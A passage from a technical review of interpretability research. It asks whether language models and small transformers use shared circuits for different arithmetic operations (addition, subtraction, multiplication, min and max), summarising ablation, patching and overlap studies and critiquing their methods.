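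Divisors of n let a model work out part of the answer from part of the input. When n = 20, whether a sum or product is odd depends only on whether each operand is odd. This information helps with both operations but determines the answer differently in each. For 7 and 9, both odd, the sum is 16 (even) and the product is 3 (odd). When n = 43, wrapping around can change whether a result is odd or even, so the sum of 22 and 22 is 1, which is odd even though both operands are even.

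To test their explanation, the group replaced the addition table with a random one. a + b still equalled b + a, but the answers were no longer related to the size or parity of the numbers. Joint training with max and median made the random table harder to learn, and the mixed models needed twice as many parameters. The paper gives their accuracy as 60% in the text and about 20% in the figure captions, but either figure means that joint training did not help.

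This control also counts against the explanation that the benefit comes from learning to find the operands, move them to the right position and write out the working. Max, median and addition all require these steps, but so does shuffled addition, which did not benefit.

The group's transfer experiment is less conclusive. They trained a small model on max and median, then gradually changed its training data to addition. The model learned addition at a size where models trained only on addition failed. It forgot max and median but kept its structured embeddings. Both and colleagues conclude that the representations caused the benefit, but the model's attention and MLP weights also carried over when the task changed. Copying only the embeddings into an untrained model would have isolated their effect.

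### Does faster joint learning show shared computation?

These results are good evidence of a shared representation of numbers but weak evidence of shared computation. Two operations can read the same embeddings and then do different things with them, as the example of 7 and 9 shows. The group did not identify the circuits for any task and lists this as future work.

The usual overlap score would be of little use for the main design, which has one attention head and one MLP block, applied four times in a row. Every task has to use both, so the circuits for any two tasks would be identical at that level. Differences could appear only among the neurons inside the MLP block, or in how much each of the four passes contributes.

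Both and colleagues compared the activity of attention and MLP blocks in a more conventional three-layer model. They gave addition problems to one model trained only on addition and another trained on max, median and addition, then measured the size of each last-layer block's output relative to its input. The jointly trained model had slightly larger attention outputs, by 0.18 standard deviations, and smaller MLP outputs, by 0.34. The group suggests that joint training shifts some of the work to attention. But a large output may have little effect on the answer, and they compared two models, whereas overlap concerns two tasks in the same model.

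The failed pairings don't rule out sharing either. Suppose addition and the alternating sum used completely separate components, and each needed as many as it does when trained alone. A model that did both would have to be about twice as large as a model that did one. If the joint model is the same size as an addition-only model, the two tasks probably share some components, even though the pairing counts as having no benefit.

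### Which components do addition and subtraction share?

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) looked directly for shared components. They trained 46 small models on ordinary whole-number arithmetic: 16 on addition, 7 on subtraction and 23 on both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes per million questions. The models could not have memorised the answers, because they were trained on new questions at every step and have only about 10 million parameters, while five-digit addition alone has 10 billion possible questions.

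The group found that the accurate models split addition into sub-tasks. For each pair of digits, a model computes the last digit of their sum and one of three carry states (carry, no carry or uncertain). The carry is uncertain when the digits sum to 9. Subtraction works the same way, with a difference in place of the sum and a borrow in place of the carry. The borrow is uncertain when the two digits are equal. If the answer is negative, the model needs to subtract the digits in the opposite order.

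Quirke and colleagues searched each model for nodes that perform these sub-tasks. A node is an attention head or MLP block at a particular token position. To count, a node had to attend to the right digits and come at the right stage of the calculation, and ablating it had to damage the answers that depended on its sub-task. All 27 accurate models that could add had a node for every sub-task the algorithm requires, although different models used different heads.

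The group reports detailed counts for one mixed model that began with weights copied from an addition model. It used 96 nodes in total, of which 48 were copied:

| Type of question | Nodes used, out of 96 | Copied nodes used, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 (88%) |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 70 | 40 (83%) |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 53 | 29 (60%) |

These counts don't determine the overlap. Addition and positive-answer subtraction must share at least 35 nodes, because 61 + 70 is 35 more than 96, and they could share as many as 61. The Jaccard index is therefore between 0.36 and 0.87. If the two sets were chosen at random from the 96 nodes, they would share about 44, and the index would be about 0.51. The counts alone are compatible with no more sharing than chance would produce.

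What the nodes compute is better evidence. Nodes that had found only the last digit of a sum typically came to produce three results at once. For the digits 7 and 3, these are 0 for addition, 4 for positive-answer subtraction and 6 for negative-answer subtraction. Nodes that had handled carries came to handle borrows too. In the last layer, the same MLP blocks combined the carry or borrow with the digit for all three types of question.

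An overlap score would correctly count such a node as shared, but the node computes several answers in parallel, from which the model later selects one, rather than performing a single operation that serves every question. The carry and the borrow also remain partly separate. One model represented the borrow in both types of subtraction along almost the same direction in activation space, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The similarity between those directions and the addition carry's direction was only about 0.21.

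Copying in the addition weights could have caused this reuse, but the group found the same pattern in models that learned addition and subtraction together from scratch. Judging by the paper's failure counts, four of the nine models trained that way met the accuracy standard. This is better evidence that training produces shared components without copied weights, though the sample is small. The copied components also had to change to work for subtraction, since accuracy fell when the researchers restored the original addition weights every 100 steps.

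### Did ablation find the whole circuit?

Quirke and colleagues checked their circuits by keeping only the nodes they had identified and setting all the others to their average activations. In a five-digit addition model, the 48 identified nodes, out of 152, preserved 94% of the original accuracy, while a random set of 48 preserved none of it. When they used a harsher ablation, replacing the other nodes' activations with those from different questions, the identified nodes preserved 62%.

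In the same test, two mixed models kept 89% and 92% of their addition accuracy, but only 19% to 66% of their subtraction accuracy, depending on the model and the sign of the answer. In the six-digit model, the researchers traced the loss to a group of last-layer heads that deliver the borrow. Several heads carry the same information, so ablating one does almost nothing, and the original search missed them. Adding about ten nodes back raised subtraction accuracy to at least 94% of its original level. Randomly chosen nodes had little effect until the researchers added about 80.

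Measuring overlap on the original sets would have compared a nearly complete addition circuit with a subtraction circuit that lacked important heads. If addition used those heads too, the measured overlap would have been too low. The problem may be worse in bigger models, because the gap between the effects of ablating a single node and ablating all the nodes for a sub-task grew with the number of digits.

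### Different operations in different forms

Addition may have less in common with max than with subtraction. *Four algorithms in one tiny brain* (Yudin, 2026), an unreviewed blog post, describes a transformer with 4.8 million parameters that learned modular division, modular addition, max and parity (whether a + b is odd or even). At the end of the network, the vectors for different sums formed a ring in ordinary number order. The vectors for division formed a ring only when Yudin reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn division into subtraction. For max, the vectors lay along a curve from small to large, and the model seemed to use attention to copy the larger operand.

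Addition and parity shared one direction, which separates odd numbers from even ones. The same shapes appeared in all five training runs. But Yudin compared the geometry of the tasks, not the heads and neurons used for them, so the same components could have produced several of the shapes.

### Why pretrained language models may differ

Small models benefit more than large ones from sharing machinery across operations. Both and colleagues measured the smallest model that could learn each mixture, where reusing a representation saves the most capacity. A language model with billions of parameters has room for a separate mechanism for each operation.

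The training data also differ. Quirke and colleagues deliberately made 60% of their questions difficult, mostly by giving them long carries, because models trained on random questions failed on the difficult ones. Ordinary text probably contains few long carries and repeats facts such as 3 × 7 = 21 many times, which would favour stored answers and heuristics.

Modular arithmetic is only partly like ordinary arithmetic. The last digit of a sum or product is its remainder after division by 10, so a representation that helps with modular problems could help a language model find that digit, but it would not be enough to find the others. When researchers study a single prediction, such as the token after "3 × 7 =", most language models also have to answer without the fixed, step-by-step format that the list models learned.

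Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply to large language models, which they say add using different, hybrid circuits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) partly supports that caution. For addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B, it ranked neurons by Fisher score, which measures how well a neuron's activation separates different digit values. In layers 15 to 17, the top 100 neurons for the two operations overlapped by 1% to 32%, depending on the layer and the position of the digit. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the reuse in small models, because Quirke and colleagues treat a whole MLP block at one position as a single node. A block can therefore count as shared even if addition and subtraction use different neurons inside it.

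## Do language models use the same components for different arithmetic operations?

Language models seem to use some of the same components for different arithmetic operations. In the pretrained models studied, several operations depend on the same attention heads to read the operands, and addition and subtraction usually have more in common with each other than with multiplication or division. These studies cover only those four operations, so they provide direct evidence about sum and product but not about min or max. Most compared operations by ablation or by inspecting maps of important heads, and few computed an overlap score.

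### Heads that read the numbers and the operator

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, searched for the components that Meta's Llama 2 7B needs for each operation. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, they replaced the output at the last position with the head's output on a prompt without a calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to" instead of "42 plus 34 is equal to". They held all the other heads fixed, so the change could reach the answer only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks.

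Fewer than 5% of the heads had much effect on the logit of the correct answer, and most of those were in layers 12 to 17. Head 12.22 (head 22 in layer 12) had the largest effect, lowering the logit by 14%. Heads 12.22 and 13.11 attended mainly to the operands, while 11.8 and 14.2 attended to operators such as "+" and "plus". MLP blocks mattered only from about layer 17 on.

Ablating the ten most important heads cut accuracy by 69%, whereas ablating random heads changed it by about 2% at most. The damage was fairly specific to arithmetic. Without the key heads, the model's score on a set of humanities questions fell only from 42.9% to 42.6%.

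Zhang and colleagues report that addition and subtraction have almost the same key heads, but with different effect sizes. Multiplication and division had more key heads, which they attribute to those operations being more complex. They found five key heads for exponentiation, including all four operand and operator heads named above.

They computed an overlap only between simple arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The two lists of ten heads had six in common, for a Jaccard index of 6/14 = 0.43. Two random sets of ten heads would share about 0.1 on average. The group then tested what the overlap meant by ablating the two groups of heads separately:

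| Heads ablated | Change in accuracy, simple arithmetic | Change in accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The six shared heads | −56% | −52% |
| The four heads found only with GSM8K | −2% | −26% |

The four extra heads attended mostly to ordinary words. A similar test on addition and multiplication would show whether the additional multiplication heads do something that addition doesn't need.

The corrupted prompt probably made the operations look more alike. Replacing "plus" or "times" with "nothing" removes the calculation, so a head that only detects that a calculation is needed would count as important for every operation. Holding the other heads fixed also hides any head that works by changing what a later head does, which is one way a model could select the operation.

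### Ablating one head at a time

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, came to a different conclusion about a similar model. They switched off each of the 1,024 heads in the original Llama 7B in turn, by setting its parameters to zero, and measured accuracy on 1,600 two-digit problems. Only three heads reduced overall accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and each affected some operations much more than others:

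| Head switched off | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 94.4% | 56.6% | 51.4% |
| 17.22 | 42.9% | 72.3% | 50.5% | 48.2% |
| 15.9 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 50.9% | 29.5% |
| 14.19 | 92.5% | 93.2% | 51.3% | 13.8% |

Addition depends heavily on head 17.22, which division barely needs, and the reverse is true of head 14.19. Unless other heads can take over, this rules out the simplest account, in which each head delivers the operands for every operation. If 17.22 did that, division would also fail without it.

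Whether addition and subtraction share head 17.22 depends on the wording of the prompt. Switching it off removed 56% of the original accuracy on addition but only 23% on subtraction, averaged over the four wordings in the table. In a follow-up experiment with one of those wordings, the losses were 58% and 53%. An overlap measured with a single wording could therefore differ considerably from one measured with several.

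No single head was very important for multiplication. Switching off the one that Yu and Ananiadou list as most important reduced accuracy by only 7% to 11% of its original value, depending on the number of digits. Multiplication may use many heads with small effects, or several that can replace one another. Switching off heads one at a time can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The pattern also varied between models. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, switching off head 13.9 reduced accuracy from 78.6% to 41.8% on subtraction but only from 97% to 94% on addition. So GPT-J, unlike Llama, relies on a head for subtraction that it hardly uses for addition.

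Zhang and colleagues emphasise shared heads, and Yu and Ananiadou emphasise specialised ones, but their results are compatible. A head can contribute to the logit of the correct answer on all four operations without being essential to most of them, because the correct answer may still have the highest logit after the head is removed. The operations would then appear to share many heads when measured by logit effects but few when measured by accuracy. The two studies also used different generations of Llama, which may explain some of the disagreement.

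### Neurons for answers

Yu and Ananiadou next looked for the neurons through which these heads act. They measured how much each neuron raised the log-probability of the correct answer, first in the normal model and then with a head switched off, and ranked the neurons by the difference. For "3 + 5 =", switching off head 17.22 affected a neuron in layer 28 the most, reducing its activation from 6.2 to 0.95. This neuron's output vector pointed towards tokens such as "8", "eight", "VIII" and the French "huit".

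On one-digit addition and subtraction, ablating the top 99 neurons for each problem eliminated all correct answers. Ablating all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 reduced accuracy by only 3.9%. For division with head 14.19, the top 99 neurons were also important, but keeping only those neurons reduced accuracy by 49%.

A neuron that promotes "eight" could be useful for 3 + 5, 2 × 4 and 16 ÷ 2. If so, the neuron overlap between operations depends partly on whether the test problems have the same answers. Min, max, sum and product each give a different answer for the list 3, 7, so neurons like this one would lower the overlap on that list even if the model calculated all four answers in a similar way.

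A pruning experiment suggests that a model reuses neurons across arithmetic problems. Yu and Ananiadou found the top 500 neurons for every one-digit problem in all four operations and removed the rest from layers 17 to 31, leaving about 8,300, or 5% of the neurons in those layers. If each problem's 500 neurons were all in those layers and no two problems shared any, 17 problems would have been enough to account for all 8,300. After light fine-tuning, the pruned model solved 82.3% of two-digit problems, compared with 89.3% for a fine-tuned model without pruning and 17.1% for one with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. But the experiment pooled the operations, so the reuse might have been mostly between problems with the same operation.

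The two researchers believe that the important heads store parameters for memorised one-digit facts. Their evidence is that switching off head 17.22 caused a 59% loss on additions without a carry, such as 15 + 32, and a 57% loss on those with one, such as 15 + 37. This counts against the idea that the head handles only carrying, but it doesn't show that the head stores facts, because a head that supplied operands to a general addition procedure would also be needed in both cases.

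### Expressions with more than one operation

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, studied expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2), mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used EAP-IG to score connections separately at each token position. The top 1% of connections recovered 85% of the model's performance on average. The researchers sorted the expressions into ten categories by the operators they contained and computed the Jaccard index between the categories' sets of important heads.

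The index was high in three regions: expressions with addition or subtraction, expressions with multiplication, and expressions with division. The same regions appeared both for heads that move information within the expression and for heads that carry it to the final position. Li and colleagues conclude that the model activates different sets of heads for different types of operation.

This agrees with the earlier evidence that addition and subtraction share more with each other than with the other two operations. It is weaker evidence that the calculations themselves use different components, because the group made the corrupted prompts by randomly changing either the operands or the operators. A head that only detects "×" could therefore appear in every multiplication circuit and help create the multiplication region.

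For some expressions, they found that the intermediate result (4 in the example above) became readable at the last position from about layer 31, then faded as the final result became readable. A model that works this way performs the second operation in later MLP blocks than the first. Its addition circuit could therefore differ depending on whether the addition came first or second, even if the model added in the same way each time.

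### Numbers on a helix

The studies so far locate important components but say little about how the components represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark investigated this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the vector at a number's position after the first layer had two kinds of structure. One component grew roughly in proportion to the number, and others repeated at regular intervals. They combined the two in a formula for the vector that represents a number a:

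helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The list in brackets has nine entries, and the matrix C, fitted by linear regression, maps them into the model's activation space. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so the position gives the last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd and even numbers. A circle combined with steady growth along a line makes a helix.

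To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the two researchers patched the fitted helix for the first number into a corrupted problem with a different first number. For addition, the helix restored most of the effect of patching in the real activation. It restored more than the nine directions chosen by principal component analysis, which preserve as much variation as possible without assuming any shape. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any arrangement of the numbers.

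### The Clock algorithm for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add numbers by adding their angles on a circle. When T = 10, each unit is 36°, so 3 is at 108° and 7 is at 252°. These add up to 360°, which is the same as 0°, so the sum ends in 0. When T = 100, each unit is 3.6°, and 10.8° + 25.2° = 36°, which is the angle for 10. They call this the Clock algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on small networks trained on modular addition.

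In GPT-J, they divide the calculation into four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A small set of heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position.
3. MLP blocks 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b, with help from a few heads.
4. MLP blocks 19 to 27 and a few heads convert that helix into logits for the answer.

Patching supports this division of roles. Of the 20 most important heads, 11 mainly delivered the helices for a and b, five wrote the helix for a + b directly to the output, and four did both. At some layers, the nine-dimensional helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last position's activation better than 27 principal components did. The inputs to the most important neurons also had the same periods as the helix.

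GPT-J's mistakes fit the account too. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, so the last digit was right. These errors were no more common on problems with a carry. The researchers suspect they arise in the final step, when the model converts the helix into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the third step, which combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they have not found the multiplication in the network. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, which they think may use other methods as well. The heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama are one candidate.

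### How well does the helix explain other operations?

The two researchers repeated the patching test on five other tasks in GPT-J. The table gives the rise in the logit of the correct answer at the best layer:

| Task | Real activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Helix as a share of real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 86% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 95% |
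| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 66% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 113% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 68% |

The helix has some causal effect on every task, which is good evidence that the tasks share a representation of numbers. But on division, multiplication and the equation, it had less effect than nine principal components, so the model must also use information about the number *a* that the helix leaves out.

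The tests of other operations are also narrower than the test of addition. Each used a fixed second number, and a model could compute a × 1.5 for even a by adding half of a to a, without a general multiplication procedure. The answer to the equation is a copy of a number in the prompt, as are the answers to min and max. If copying depends on information outside the helix, min and max may depend on it too.

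### Sharing a number format without sharing an operation

As with the embeddings in the small models, a shared helix doesn't imply a shared calculation. To find the last digit of 3 + 7, a model can add the angles for 3 and 7, which are 108° and 252°. To find the last digit of 3 × 7, it would have to multiply the angle for 7 by three. That gives 756°, or two full turns plus 36°, which is the angle for numbers ending in 1. Max requires no rotation, since the model has to compare the two numbers and return the larger one.

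Attribution would give high scores to the components that write the helices and the heads that move them, whatever the operation. If the answer were also a helix, several operations could use the same late MLP blocks to turn it into a token. Attribution could then overlap heavily between addition and multiplication at the beginning and end of the calculation, even if the model used different mechanisms in the middle. In GPT-J, MLP blocks 14 to 18 would be the most informative place to look, since that is where the two helices for addition become one.

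This is a prediction, because Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the Clock algorithm only on addition. Testing the prediction would require comparing the neurons within those blocks. *Modular Arithmetic* reported low neuron overlap between addition and subtraction, which is consistent with different mechanisms in the middle, but a neuron can separate digit values without the model using it.

### The same expression in digits and in words

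A circuit for addition might depend on the symbols in the prompt rather than on the calculation. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this as part of a study of whether language models separate language from arithmetic, as human brains appear to. They compared ten tasks in five models, with 500 prompt pairs per task. Four of the tasks used the same set of three-number expressions:

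- calculate the answer to 2 * 12 + 3
- calculate the answer to "two times twelve plus three"
- write 2 * 12 + 3 in words, without calculating
- write "two times twelve plus three" in digits, without calculating

The other tasks were school maths word problems, two parsing tasks and three language tests, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". For each task, the group ranked connections with EAP-IG and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit.

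The Jaccard index was low for most pairs of tasks. It was relatively high between the two calculation tasks and between the two conversion tasks, but not between calculating an expression and spelling it out. The overlap thus depended more on what the model had to do with the expression than on whether the prompt used digits or words.

Cross-task faithfulness shows a less clear separation. The values below are relative to the score of the tested task's own circuit, calculated from the raw scores that Kisako and colleagues report:

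| Model | Calculation in words, tested on digits | Spelling out, tested on digits | Verb agreement, tested on digits | Calculation in digits, tested on spelling out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

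In the Llama and Qwen models, the circuit for calculating in words did nearly as well on digits as the digit circuit. This is strong evidence that the two formats use many of the same important connections. In Gemma, the word circuit was hardly better than the spelling circuit, but Gemma solved only 41% of the word-format problems, so its word circuit may not represent a working method.

The spelling circuit recovered between 61% and 85% of what the arithmetic circuit did, although spelling out an expression requires no calculation. The circuit for verb agreement recovered 40% to 52% in four of the five models, even though choosing between "is" and "are" has almost nothing to do with arithmetic. So some of the apparent sharing must come from connections that are useful for many tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a small set of high-impact connections supports several tasks, which would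 also explain how faithfulness can be high when the Jaccard index is low.

The spelling circuit still did better than the agreement circuit in every model. It probably includes connections that arithmetic also uses to read the numbers and carry them to the last position. The group scored only the first token of each answer, so for 2 * 12 + 3 the spelling circuit only had to produce "two". When they scored whole answers in Qwen3 8B, the results for the two conversion tasks were broadly similar, but the group had still chosen the circuits using first tokens.

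### Does the spelling circuit really do arithmetic?

The top 2.5% of connections may be too many for one task and too few for another. The spelling circuits had raw faithfulness scores of at least 0.92, while the circuits for calculation in digits scored 0.41 to 0.61. Kisako and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on each task.

They report this analysis for Qwen3 8B. The spelling circuits became less able to do arithmetic, and arithmetic and language separated more clearly. The group's explanation is that the fixed-size spelling circuits included extra connections that spelling didn't need, some of which were useful for arithmetic.

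That is plausible, but the result would be similar if the two tasks shared a real mechanism. The spelling circuit had to shrink under the new rule, and the arithmetic circuit presumably had to grow. A smaller circuit will tend to recover less of any other task. One could separate the two explanations by adding connections back to the small spelling circuit, once in random order and once in order of their spelling scores, and checking whether arithmetic recovers more slowly in the random order.

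One of the parsing tasks asked which term to calculate first in expressions such as 6 + 2 * 5. If a model worked out the order of operations before calculating, the circuit for this task should be useful for arithmetic. In the three Qwen models, it was no more useful than the circuit for verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may compute several terms at once, perhaps with memorised answers or heuristics. But naming the first term may use different components from applying the correct order, in which case the result is only weak evidence about how the models calculate.

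These experiments use expressions that mix addition, subtraction and multiplication, so they don't compare one operation with another. An arithmetic circuit that works equally well for digits and words could contain one mechanism for all three operations or a separate mechanism for each. Researchers could search for each operation's circuit separately, using the same numbers and the same two formats. This would show whether the overlap between addition and multiplication is closer to the overlap between digits and words or to the overlap between calculating and spelling out.

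## Is there one mechanism behind min and max?

Min and max are the most likely of the four operations to share components, because both compare the numbers and differ only in which one they return. But no published study appears to have compared the components a pretrained language model uses for each. The closest evidence comes from research on how GPT-2 picks years later than a given year, research on how a newer model finds a maximum, and a theorem about attention heads that must support both operations.

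### Shared comparison or separate selectors

A model could compare 3 with 7 once, record that the second number is larger, and then use the word "min" or "max" to decide which number to return. This is the shared comparison hypothesis. Alternatively, the model could have separate selectors, one that finds the larger number and another that finds the smaller, with neither using the other's result. The two hypotheses predict different patterns of attribution:

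| Stage of the calculation | Shared comparison | Separate selectors |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the numbers (early layers) | Same components | Same components |
| Comparing the numbers (middle layers) | Same components | Different components |
| Choosing which number to return (later layers) | Some components combine the comparison with the word "min" or "max" | Each selector has already chosen |
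| Writing the answer (last layers) | Same components | Same components |

As with addition and multiplication, high overlap between min and max in the first and last layers would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Scoring heads and MLP blocks separately wouldn't be enough to show one either. Li and Subramani found that, for every pair of tasks they compared, the shared components were mostly MLP blocks, while most heads belonged to only one task. Min and max could show the same pattern without using the same mechanism to compare their inputs.

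A model could also switch between the operations before it compares the numbers. Since min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b), it could reverse its number scale for minimum prompts and use the max mechanism from then on. The overlap would be high from the comparison onward.

This early switch is possible only if the word "min" comes before the numbers. In a prompt such as "3, 7: min =", a language model's activations at the 3 and the 7 cannot depend on the later word "min", so they are identical for min and max. The two tasks may still use different parts of those activations.

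### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is a two-digit number above 32. On average, the model assigned valid end years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

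To find the circuit, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01 and patched the resulting activations along particular paths through the network. Almost every year in the century is later than 1701, so a component that receives this input no longer helps rule out 1715 as the end of a war that began in 1732.

In the circuit, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year to the final position, where MLP blocks 8 to 11 raise the logits of later years. The model kept about 89% of its original performance when only this circuit received the real start year. When everything except the circuit received it, the model assigned more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

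No single neuron in MLP block 10 does the comparison, because each one raises the scores of some years and lowers others in a fixed pattern, while the correct cutoff depends on the start year. The combined effects of the ten most important neurons give a rough version of greater-than, and including more neurons makes it sharper. This resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues later found for arithmetic.

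Hanna and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 used the circuit on other prompts:

| Prompt (shortened) | Correct answer | GPT-2's answer | Performance with only the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Above 32 | Above 32 | 98.8% |
| "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | Above 32 | Above 32 | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Above 32 | Above 32 | 67.8% |
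| "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Below 32 | Above 32 | Over 90% |
| "from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Below 32 | Above 32 | Over 90% |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | Above 32 | 32 | Different components |

Performance here means how much of the model's usual behaviour survived, whether or not that behaviour was correct. For the number sequence, performance rose to 90.3% when the researchers added MLP block 7 and two more heads.

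GPT-2 therefore used the circuit on two kinds of prompt that called for a smaller number, but did not use it on "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have given a correct answer. GPT-2 also used the circuit to continue short random sequences, usually with a number above the last one. The circuit seems to respond to contexts in which numbers normally increase rather than to the meaning of "greater" or "smaller".

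### Between memorisation and general ability

Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. In favour of generality, GPT-2 found the relevant number in several kinds of context and applied the same circuit to it. The inputs to the MLP blocks also arranged the years in numerical order, as one might expect if the model compared them by size.

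But the researchers struggled to show that the model used this ordering. Removing the dimensions that displayed the ordering made little difference. When they removed all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. GPT-2 also could not perform less-than or equal-to comparisons, which a general understanding of order would make possible.

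The circuit could even be a lookup table. The heads would supply the start year, and the MLP blocks would upweight the years stored as coming after it. The table would be small, since there are fewer than 100 possible start years. It would count as a lookup by the definitions used here, even though GPT-2 can apply it in several contexts.

Later research, including *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), still uses the circuit as a reference case. *Beyond Components* (2025) examined three of its heads more closely and identified a few narrow directions the heads use to locate the numbers. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that, in a larger model, a greater-than circuit overlapped little with the circuits for two non-numerical tasks.

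The GPT-2 result shows that a model can learn one direction of comparison without the other, so a comparison circuit doesn't necessarily include a way to reverse the comparison. This is limited evidence about min and max, because GPT-2 had to produce the second number itself, while min and max require choosing between numbers already in the prompt.

### How Qwen finds the larger of two numbers

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a task much closer to this one. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, to complete prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". It was right on every pair of distinct two-digit numbers. They propose that it works as follows:

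1. By layer 13, the model represents the size of each number along a single direction at that number's position.
2. A head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, whatever the numbers are.
3. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges.
4. MLP neurons in layer 15 combine these local comparisons into one that covers the whole range.
5. The model uses the result to find the position of the larger number and returns the number there.

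After the second step, the vector at the second number's position contains the sum

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are fixed directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a distance along its direction. The two directions are almost at right angles, so they define a plane in which every pair of numbers has its own point. A straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is.

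In the next layer, layer 14, some neurons respond only when the numbers fall within a certain range, and others compare the numbers only within such a range, rather than reading the answer directly from that line. Some layer-15 neurons are positive whenever the second number is larger and negative otherwise. The mechanism is hard to classify as either a lookup or a general operation because each layer-14 neuron covers a narrow pattern of inputs, as a heuristic neuron does, but together they support a comparison that works for all two-digit numbers.

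The numbers also lie on a curve in Qwen's activation space, much as they lie on a helix in the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. But for this task, Qwen seems to rely on a straight direction within that curved structure. Addition and max could therefore use different aspects of the same number representation.

### What patching confirmed

Hindupur and colleagues patched activations from one prompt, such as one with 60 and 10, into another with 3 and 10. When the patch worked, the model answered 3. The patched activations carried the information that the first number was larger, so the model returned the first number in the second prompt. If they had carried the value of the maximum, the model should have answered 60.

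They measured how often patches of different parts of the mechanism produced this wrong but predicted answer, on 400 pairs of prompts that they had not used to find the directions:

| Information patched | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the first number, layer 13 | 94% | – |
| Size of the second number, layer 13 | – | 78.5% |
| The plane containing both, layer 14 | 81% | 94% |
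| Result of the comparison, layer 15 | 100% | 65% |

The researchers fitted the layer-15 direction to prompts in which the first number changed, so the 65% comes from the more demanding test. The direction seems to capture much of the comparison but not all of it.

The 94% for the first number also calls for caution, because patching the model's entire activation at the same place produced the right first digit in only 7% of cases. The group found the single direction by training it to produce the predicted answer, and they acknowledge that this method can find shortcuts the model doesn't normally use. This objection applies less to the result for the second number, because that direction came from a principal component analysis that didn't use the answers.

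Hindupur and colleagues claim only that changing these directions is sufficient to change the answer, not that the directions are necessary. The numbers in each pair always had different first digits and differed by at least ten, so the patching tests didn't cover close numbers such as 71 and 73.

To find the important neurons, the group used attribution patching to rank all 37,888 neurons in the MLP blocks of layers 14 and 15, once for prompts in which the first number changed and once for prompts in which the second did. The two top-20 lists shared 12 neurons, a Jaccard index of 12/28 = 0.43. Preventing those 12 from responding made patching the plane much less effective.

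Both rankings are for max in the same model and differ only in which number the researchers changed. Their index of 0.43 is therefore a useful reference point for the overlap between the top 20 neurons for min and max.

### Would min use the same comparison?

Hindupur and colleagues tested only max. The layer-15 signal could indicate that the second number is larger or that the second number is the answer, and for max these are always the same. They differ for min, so recording the signal in prompts that begin "The minimum of" could distinguish them. If the signal still indicated which number is larger, the model would have to reverse it later, as the shared comparison hypothesis predicts.

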